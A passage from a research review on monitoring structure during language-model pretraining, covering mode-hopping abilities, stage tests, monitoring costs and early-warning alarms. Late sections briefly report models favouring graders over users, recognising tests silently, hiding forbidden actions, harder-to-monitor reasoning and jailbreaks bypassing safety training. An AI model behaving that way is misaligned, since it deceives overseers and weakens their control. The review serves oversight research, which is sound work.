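3. Add up these changes to get one curve for each token and direction. Discard directions along which the average loss rose over the run, then discard tokens whose loss rose along a remaining direction.
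4. Group tokens with similar curves.

For a direction *b*, the estimate in the second step is approximately

(*b*·*g*ₓ)(*b*·Δ*w*),

where *g*ₓ is the gradient of the loss on token *x* and Δ*w* is the change in the weights. If the gradient along *b* is −2 and the model moves 0.1 in that direction, the movement accounts for a fall of 0.2 nats. The team also added a small correction for curvature.

Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions (thousands, hundreds, tens and ones) fairly well, but it didn't separate sums that require carrying a 1 from those that don't. The table compares this with other ways of splitting the loss. A late breakthrough is one that starts after step 1,000, by which point the average loss had levelled off.

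| What the curves follow | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's whole loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss changes from individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| Loss changes along random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Loss changes along steep directions | 97% | 36% |

Random directions separated carrying almost as well as steep ones, so the choice of direction seems to matter mainly for finding late breakthroughs. The method dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, so the 36% reflects when the changes happened and doesn't measure how sudden they were.

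Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The groups' curves changed suddenly at various times, while the tokens' ordinary loss curves stayed smooth.

This is good evidence that a smooth loss curve can hide structured changes. But a sudden change along one direction may not affect what the model does, because movement along other directions can cancel it. A sudden gain on a whole task also doesn't identify the mechanism. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units (2026)* points out that the model may have acquired one reusable computation or several partial ones.

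The method would also be hard to use on a frontier run. Storing 50 directions for the reference model would take 200 TB at 4 bytes per weight. The team says the two main obstacles to scaling are the need for frequent checkpoints and the difficulty of computing the directions, although directions that take less compute may work nearly as well.

### Abilities that come and go

The averaging argument mostly assumes that a model keeps what it learns. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that large models repeatedly lose and regain some abilities. In one of their tests, the prompt contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers are the numbers 1 to 32 in order. The model then has to solve a problem such as 68 − 62. It answers 6 if it calculates, or 33 if it continues the pattern.

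The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% on this test at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such swings "mode-hopping". They found them in OLMo 3 and Apertus, at up to 70 billion parameters, on several kinds of test:

- classifying reviews after examples with the positive and negative labels swapped
- recognising true statements that sound false
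- solving puzzles with a tempting wrong answer
- working out who a person is from biographical details, then answering further questions about them

The pattern changed with model size but did not disappear. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 often kept following the shortcut and scored near 0% on one letter-counting test throughout pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter model solved more of the tests but switched back and forth on many of them.

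The reference run saves a checkpoint every 20 billion tokens, so the collapse and recovery could show up in only one checkpoint. Liu and colleagues used checkpoints about as far apart, and their dates show only when a model first learned a skill, not whether it later lost it.

### What the swings could be instead

Sampling error can't explain a fall from 81% to 0%. The test has 494 questions, so the standard error at 81% would be under 2 percentage points if the questions were independent. Wen and colleagues also averaged over four random selections of worked examples. The same models' scores on ten ordinary datasets were stable throughout pretraining, which makes a damaged checkpoint unlikely. For nearly all the tests, the team compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so the swings don't come from badly formatted responses.

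Accuracy may also exaggerate a small change. When there are only two answers, a question goes from right to wrong if the probability of the right answer falls from 51% to 49%. Wen and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and the swings remained. But this measure can exaggerate changes too. If the right answer's logit goes from 2 above the wrong one's to 2 below it, its probability falls from 88% to 12%. Plotting the difference in logits would better show how far the model's preference had moved.

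The model's answers might also jitter from one training step to the next. To test this, the team loaded a checkpoint with its optimizer state and trained it for one more step on random pretraining documents. The answers barely changed, even at a learning rate of 0.01. This rules out jitter from single steps, but neighbouring points on the curve are thousands of steps apart, so the test doesn't show how quickly a swing develops.

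Finally, the weights could be bouncing between the two sides of a valley in the loss. If so, averaging several checkpoints should give a model near the valley floor, with steadier behaviour. Wen and colleagues averaged five consecutive checkpoints, which reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

They suggest instead that general solutions compete with shortcuts for limited space in the model, and that recent training data determines which prevails. To test this, they continued training one OLMo 3 checkpoint on different selections of pretraining data. Randomly selected data produced swings on the arithmetic test, while data chosen to favour calculation or pattern-following kept the model doing whichever the data favoured. This is evidence that recent data has an effect, but only for one test and one starting checkpoint. OLMo 3's pretraining data was randomly shuffled, so two stretches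 of 20 billion tokens should be very similar. If small differences between them can change the answers, the model is probably close to a tipping point on these questions.

### One switch or many?

Scores on different datasets mostly don't rise and fall together, as they should if the whole model were switching between shortcuts and general solutions. With swapped labels, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43 between SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews. In an earlier version of the work, Wen and colleagues reported correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 among sentiment datasets, and below 0.1 between sentiment and topic classification. Paraphrased versions of the same dataset correlated strongly, so the swings seem to depend on the particular shortcut available in a text. Correlations were higher in larger models.

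Structural statistics didn't reliably track the swings either. Wen and colleagues compared effective rank and several gradient-based measures with scores on 14 datasets. After they picked the best layer for each dataset, the average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56 in absolute value, but random numbers put through the same layer selection reached about 0.4. A high effective rank went with better answers in some layers and worse answers in others.

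The swings may still matter after pretraining. The team chose two OLMo 3 checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across its tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21% on resisting attacks that write the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint also beat several others, including the final one. These differences are large, but the team selected the two checkpoints because one was unusually good and the other unusually bad.

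The main doubt is whether the swings would happen again in a new training run. All four random seeds used the same run and changed only the prompt examples, so a new run might swing at different times or on different tests. The tests are also designed so that a shortcut conflicts with the right answer, which makes them more sensitive than ordinary tasks. Some tests are very small. One had only five follow-up questions about a historical figure, each worth 20 points, and its score moved between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

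### Tests for a claimed stage

A developmental stage should last for several checkpoints, with a different trend or level on each side of its boundary. The 0% score at 2.19 trillion tokens appears to be a real property of those weights, but it doesn't count as a stage because the model returned to its earlier score 20 billion tokens later.

It should also recur in runs with different starting weights and data orders, as the first four stages of the 3-million-parameter model did.

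A stage transition should appear in more than one kind of measurement. Two statistics computed from the same eigenvalues count as one, because anything that distorts the eigenvalues affects both. The measurements don't have to change at exactly the same point in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that internal and behavioural transitions need not happen together or be equally abrupt. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a delay they will accept, or they will almost always find some change to match.

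A time-shifted null tests whether the agreement could be a coincidence:

1. Measure how close together the turns in two curves are.
2. Slide one curve along the time axis by a random amount, moving whatever runs off the end back to the beginning, and measure again.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and count how often the shifted curve agrees at least as well as the original.

Sliding a curve keeps its pattern of ups and downs, which shuffling the checkpoints would destroy. Researchers should remove the overall trend first, because sliding joins the end of the curve to its beginning, which creates an artificial jump if the curve is falling. They should also use the logarithm of the training step.

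Suppose two curves between steps 100 and 1,000,000 have one turn each. Under random shifts, the chance that the two turns fall within a factor of 1.5 of each other is about 9%. If the second curve has five well-separated turns, the chance that one of them falls that close to the first curve's turn is about 44%. A match between curves with many turns is therefore very weak evidence. Even a match that random shifts are unlikely to produce could have a shared cause, such as a drop in the learning rate.

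The most demanding test is to predict something that was not used to find the stage. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that prediction is the main way to judge whether a theory of training is accurate, and that AI researchers rarely try to predict anything except loss. A researcher might predict that a particular skill will improve after the stage boundary, or that changing the data will move the boundary.

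### Two published stages

The table applies these tests to the point where effective rank begins its second fall, and to the sequence of shortcuts in entity comparison.

| Test | Second fall in effective rank | Phases of entity comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts several saves | Passes | Passes for position; frequency is brief |
| Recurs across seeds | Not tested directly | Passes at 163M parameters; not tested in larger models |
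| Appears in more than one measure | Passes in Pythia | Not tested |
| Beats a time-shifted null | Not tested | Not tested |
| Predicts a separate change | Partly | Passes |

The second fall in effective rank lasts for most of the run in most of the models. Spectral decay is computed from the same eigenvalues as effective rank, so the independent support is the peak in Pythia's memorization score. Li and colleagues didn't use the later rise in factual accuracy to define the stage, but they didn't predict it in advance either, so this is only a partial pass. It also isn't clear whether the late second rise and fall in OLMo-2-7B should count as another stage.

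The researchers put the entity-comparison phases through a much stronger test of prediction by training 163-million-parameter models, with three seeds, on ordinary text mixed with artificial comparison questions. When the questions made up 0.1% of the data, all three phases appeared. At 0.01% or less, the models never learned to compare correctly, and at 1% they skipped the position phase. Making the names about equally common in the training text weakened the frequency phase. The researchers then found the phases in the same order in OLMo 2 models, which were trained without any artificial questions.

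The frequency phase had nearly ended by the first public OLMo 2 checkpoints, so the researchers retrained the 1-billion-parameter model for its first 1,000 steps. Within 200 steps, frequency was already the best predictor for most tasks. However, the evidence for all three phases comes from one analysis of the model's answers. Measuring the model's internals would strengthen the claim, and the researchers suggest checking whether the position phase depends on induction heads.

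The entity-comparison phases and the fall in effective rank are probably both real developments, since noise would be unlikely to produce the same order in so many models. There is better evidence about what causes the phases, but they describe only one type of question. The fall in effective rank describes the whole model, though the learning-rate schedule or another shared part of the training recipe could still affect when it begins.

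### How few large runs have repeat seeds

These questions are still open mainly because of a lack of repeat runs. PolyPythias repeats runs only up to 410 million parameters. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks (2024)* has a rare set at 7 billion parameters, with ten Llama-2 runs that differ only in their starting weights. Their checkpoints are about 10 billion tokens apart, which is too far to study an early reorganisation like Pythia's. None of the public suites discussed here includes repeat seeds for a model as large as OLMo 3 32B.

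Heineman and colleagues consider retraining large models with different seeds too compute-intensive, so they estimate a score's noise from how much it fluctuates among a run's last checkpoints. This estimate is reasonable, but it can't show whether a stage would recur in another run.

Repeating only part of a run would take less computation. Five repeats of the first 1% of the reference run would add 5% to its computation and could test the earliest stages. For a later stage, a developer could restart from a checkpoint saved before the boundary and reorder the data. If the same change happened again at about the same time, it would be unlikely to depend on a particular batch order, although it could still depend on the starting weights.

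## Could a frontier developer monitor structure routinely?

A frontier developer easily has enough compute to monitor structure routinely. Tracking task scores, representation geometry, critical sharpness and the LLC through the whole reference run would add less than half a percent to its computation. It is much less certain that the structural measurements would show anything useful that loss and task tests don't.

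### A monitoring budget

If the reference run takes 90 days, it uses about 39,000 GPUs, completes a step every 8 seconds and saves a checkpoint every 2.2 hours. The table assumes that the developer measures critical sharpness on those GPUs and has another 400 for analysing saved checkpoints. Most of the compute estimates are extrapolated from much smaller models, and the third column gives the size of the largest model each estimate is based on.

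| Measurement | Added computation | Extrapolated from | Time to a result | Engineering burden | Evidence that it finds real changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live logs | Almost none | – | 8 seconds or more | Low | Good for faults, weak for stages |
| Task tests and domain losses at every save | 0.04% | – | 5 minutes | Low | Strong for the skills tested |
| Representation geometry at every save | 0.07% | 12B | 10 minutes | Low | Moderate; similar phases in two model families |
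| Critical sharpness every 1,000 steps | 0.2% | 7B | 16 seconds | Moderate | Weak; apparently untested on known stages |
| LLC at every save, short chains | 0.13% | 6.9B | 15–75 minutes | High | Good at 3M parameters, doubtful at 1B |
| Crosscoder for one layer and 32 checkpoints | 0.02–0.04% | 6.9B | 2–4 days | Very high | Moderate; some features affect grammar |
| Susceptibilities for one checkpoint | Up to 4% | 1.4B | Up to a year | Very high | Moderate; finds known circuits in small models |

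The first five rows add up to about 370,000 GPU-hours, or 0.44% of the training computation. The 400 extra GPUs would add about 1% to the hardware, which is more than 0.44% because they would be idle part of the time. Even at the slow speed of the Pythia-6.9B estimates, they could finish the tests, the geometry and one LLC estimate in about 90 minutes, before the next save.

Recognising that a curve has changed direction takes longer than computing a value. If the developer needs five more saves to be sure, it will confirm the change 11 hours and 5,000 steps after it happened.

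Some of these measurements are harder than their compute requirements suggest. The crosscoder would take at most 37,000 GPU-hours, but it would need 1.5 PB of hidden states to cover just one layer. It also can't compare a feature before and after a change until the later checkpoints exist, so it is better for explaining changes than for warning of them. Measuring critical sharpness requires moving the live model's weights and then restoring them exactly, and a mistake could damage the run. LLC estimates need constant checking for failed sampling.

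Susceptibilities are the only measurement in the table that would take too much computation for routine use. Measuring them at ten checkpoints could take 40% as much computation as the training run.

### Does structure give earlier warning than loss and task tests?

A structural alarm gave early warning of a new capability in one careful experiment on small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* trained 30 two-layer transformers, with identical settings but different seeds, on an artificial language with repeated sequences. The models learned to copy these sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's attention to the previous token passed a fixed threshold. This happened a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, and its timing predicted almost perfectly the order in which the 30 models learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.977).

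A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well, but gave a median of only 50 steps' warning, even with the best threshold chosen afterwards. Copying improved slightly before the main jump, but this early improvement was unrelated to the jump's timing. For this ability, the structural signal gave more warning than either the loss or an early task score.

The experiment also tested for false alarms, which few studies of training do. It included 15 models that could never learn to copy, either because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer, and the alarm went off in none of them. A second language was designed to cause false alarms. In it, the next token depended on the previous one, so previous-token heads were useful even without copying, and the alarm went off in all ten models that couldn't learn to copy. The best alarm combined structure with a task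 test by requiring the head's signal and a small improvement in copying at the same time. This removed the false alarms and still gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning in models that did learn to copy.

The length of the warning depended on the training recipe. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability. Across 80 runs, though, the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance. The resulting rule was that an alarm at step *t* means the ability will appear between steps 1.11*t* and 1.36*t*. This held in all five runs at a previously unused learning rate.

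If that ratio applied to the reference run, an alarm at step 100,000 would give one to three days' notice. An alarm at step 100 would give 1.5 to 5 minutes, which is too short for people to do much. There is no evidence yet that the ratio holds for other abilities or for large models.

The method also requires knowing which structure comes before the ability. Researchers know this for copying but not for most of the abilities that worry developers. General statistics, which don't require such knowledge, did worse in the same paper's experiments on grokking, in which a small network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. One statistic, based on the spectrum of internal activity, seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs and was reacting mostly to the changes the experiment had made to training. Another monitor, tuned to avoid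 false alarms on ordinary runs, gave 10,400 steps' warning on those runs but stopped working when the training recipe changed. This is a serious problem for frontier developers, who rarely train two large models with the same recipe.

*Feature Lottery?* (2026) gives weaker evidence from a small image model. After a change to the training settings, a statistic computed from hidden states left its normal course about eight epochs (passes through the data) before the model's accuracy at grouping images did. In one of the two gradual cases, accuracy then rose, so the statistic would have raised an alarm about an improvement. Each condition had only one run, and the thresholds were set after the results were known. *OUI as a Structural Observable* (2026) proposes a different activation statistic as an early warning for large pretraining runs, but doesn't demonstrate it at that scale.

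Loss alone may sometimes give enough warning. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models of different sizes learned a toy recall task. The larger models needed fewer examples, but nearly all the models learned one part of the task at about the same pretraining loss, 0.065. A developer who had found such a threshold in small models could watch for it in a large one. In an ordinary language model, the loss on a narrow domain would probably be a better guide than the average loss.

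In larger models, structural signals have a better record of detecting faults than of detecting new abilities. Huang and colleagues deliberately introduced a rounding fault in an 8-billion-parameter model, and structural signals showed it well before the loss rose. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for a new ability in a model that large.

### What would an alarm lead to?

A turn in a structural curve shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is bad, because healthy models reorganise too. A developer should therefore start by investigating further, and require stronger evidence before responding in more disruptive ways.

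| Response on the reference run | GPU-hours | Delay to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Score the 25-million-token reserve set on one save | 35 | None |
| Train two branches for 1,000 steps, one with changed data | 170,000 | About 4 hours, using the training GPUs |
| Roll back 10,000 steps and train again | 830,000 | 22 hours |
| Halt for a day | 930,000, idle | 24 hours |

For a closer look, the developer might run the reserve tests, use a linear probe, and swap output layers between neighbouring checkpoints. If a skill seems to be developing badly, they can test a data change on a branch before applying it to the main run. Wen and colleagues' experiment with selected training data for OLMo 3 suggests that this can work on a small scale.

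Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint helps only if the developer also removes the cause of the change, because training again on the same batches with the same settings would probably reproduce it. The model also has to relearn anything useful it had learned since that checkpoint.

A structural alarm alone would rarely justify halting training. A model in pretraining predicts text and isn't yet acting as an agent, so the developer can usually keep training while it investigates, and decide later whether to proceed to reinforcement learning or deployment. Halting makes more sense if tests show that the model already has a dangerous ability and the developer can't keep the weights secure.

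How much compute a false alarm wastes depends almost entirely on how the developer responds. The 100 curves in the earlier example would show about five false turns in a run. Scoring the reserve set on ten saves around each turn would take under 2,000 GPU-hours for all five. Halting the run for a day after each turn would waste 4.6 million GPU-hours in total, more than 5% of the run.

Most alarms could be false even with a fairly good monitor. Suppose one run in ten has a hidden problem, and the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those runs and in 20% of healthy ones. In 100 runs, it would raise 9 correct alarms and 18 false ones. A developer would have to estimate these rates from many smaller runs, including some with deliberate faults, because they can't be estimated from a single frontier run.

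### The case for studying training, and the case against

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares the study of finished models to an autopsy. On this view, watching training could let developers foresee unsafe behaviour and prevent it. Biderman and colleagues argue more broadly against what they call a "fix it in post" mentality, in which developers train a model first and then try to correct its behaviour with fine-tuning and filters. As evidence that such corrections are fragile, they cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data, or putting a request in the past tense, got around a model's safety training.

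They propose judging progress by three abilities, each harder than the last:

1. **Predicting training:** forecasting a property of a model before the run finishes, and ideally before it starts.
2. **Intervening in training:** recognising that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirecting it.
3. **Designing training:** choosing the properties in advance and building a procedure that reliably produces them.

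Prediction works well for loss and has had some success with benchmarks. There is also some evidence that checkpoints, which are partly trained copies of a model, help with prediction. In earlier work on memorization, a large model's checkpoints predicted what it would finally memorize better than smaller, fully trained models did, though not well enough to identify the particular passages. With good forecasts, a developer could see that a model was starting to memorize private information and change the training data in time.

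Design is much further off. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show the same share of women in each profession as there is in reality. Matching the training images to that share doesn't achieve this, and they say no current training method does.

Structural monitoring has begun to help with prediction, and the best example is copying in small models. It is much less useful for intervention, because researchers seldom know what a structural change means for later behaviour, and it is even less useful for design.

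One of the opposing views Biderman and colleagues discuss is that engineering is enough, since developers keep building better models through large experiments, benchmarks and fixes. The record of the last few years strongly supports this. Moonshot, for example, kept Kimi K2's attention scores under control with a simple threshold and without any theory of developmental stages. Biderman and colleagues accept that these methods work but argue that success at one scale is weak evidence of success at the next, and that developers can't anticipate failures they don't understand. Their reply is most convincing for properties that nobody has thought to test. Engineering seems to work well enough for preventing crashes and improving known skills.

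Others think that neural networks are too complex, or their training too random, for a useful theory. Biderman and colleagues answer that scaling laws are useful without being exact, and that thermodynamics and genetics make good predictions about random processes. The repeated Pythia runs reached similar accuracy but gave different answers, which suggests that both sides are partly right. A theory might therefore predict when a kind of skill will develop without predicting how the model will answer a particular question.

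A third view is that safety researchers should reduce immediate harm first, because developers will deploy models before understanding them more deeply. Biderman and colleagues call this concern legitimate, but blame many recurring failures, such as jailbreaks, on patching finished models. Deployed systems are already causing harm, though, and a researcher who investigates a real incident will probably do more good this year than one who refines LLC estimates. The two kinds of work compete mainly for skilled people, because routine monitoring takes so little computation.

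Automation could relieve the shortage of people to do the monitoring. An AI system could run the same probes and reserve tests after every alarm, and researchers could check the cases that still looked strange. Some people also expect AI systems to take over the research and find patterns that humans can't follow. Biderman and colleagues worry that this would produce better models without understanding.

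### What developers say they do

The most established forecast is of a model's final loss. A developer trains a series of smaller models, fits a curve to their final losses and extends it to the planned size. According to Biderman and colleagues, AI labs use such forecasts to plan runs and to notice early when a run isn't going as expected. They base this on private conversations and say they know of no clear public account.

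Developers also test models before training is complete, and the results can affect their plans. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's threshold for critical cybersecurity capability. This was one of two developments that led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, which it said were guiding the pace of its work. Earlier joint research by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research compared models' behaviour over the course of reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises one developmental finding directly relevant to safety, that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for.

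Much of the published attention is on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This focus is reasonable because models learn to act as agents during reinforcement learning, but it leaves pretraining less closely examined.

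Anthropic's interpretability team also now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Previously, it aimed mainly to understand neural networks completely by breaking them down into interpretable parts. One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

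The team has had more success translating internal activity into text than explaining whole networks. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one version. One module turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so.

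This approach could eventually help with stage detection, because a description is much easier to interpret than an effective rank. But both modules start as copies of the model under study, and early in pretraining that model can't write coherent text. A developer might get around this by starting from a later checkpoint, although the modules would then have to learn to read an earlier model's activations.

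Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. The two changes suggest that two of the teams best placed to develop structural monitoring of pretraining see more value elsewhere for now, but neither is evidence that such monitoring doesn't work.

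The closest public accounts of structural monitoring in large pretraining runs come from developers of open models. The developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra and Step 3.5 Flash tracked activations, but they were looking for faults. It isn't clear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google computes effective rank, degeneracy or similar statistics on its own runs. The three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* cover how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

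### What outsiders can check

Researchers outside a frontier developer usually have no intermediate checkpoints to measure. They also don't know the order of the training data, so they can't repeat part of a run or tell whether a bend in a curve coincides with a change in the data mixture. Even if they had both, computing resources would be a problem. Downloading the reference run's 2 PB of weights at 10 gigabits per second would take about 19 days. Loading one checkpoint would fill 25 GPUs with 80 GB each, and an LLC estimate would need more than 200 such GPUs.

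Some outsiders are now getting partial access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for several of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | Task | Relevant access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected checkpoints and relevant training data |
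| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Relevant checkpoints from that run |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing model internals | Work inside OpenAI, mainly for its own researchers |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after pretraining | Six weeks on site |

Goodfire's task is the closest to structural monitoring. Goodfire says it will publish findings as the work progresses, which could provide some of the first outside evidence on whether internal measurements help with a frontier run. But the task description doesn't specify whether the work includes pretraining. METR's first assessment and Transluce's pilot concern later stages of training.

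Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but the pilot is apparently much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research has six people and four months for the work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how these removals affect what readers can judge. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

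Outsiders can do more when a model is fully open. In September 2026, Ai2, the research institute that develops OLMo, described how Goodfire had used the institute's open data and software for preference training. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the model's behaviour would change, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Checkpoints alone wouldn't have been enough, because this kind of tracing requires the training data.
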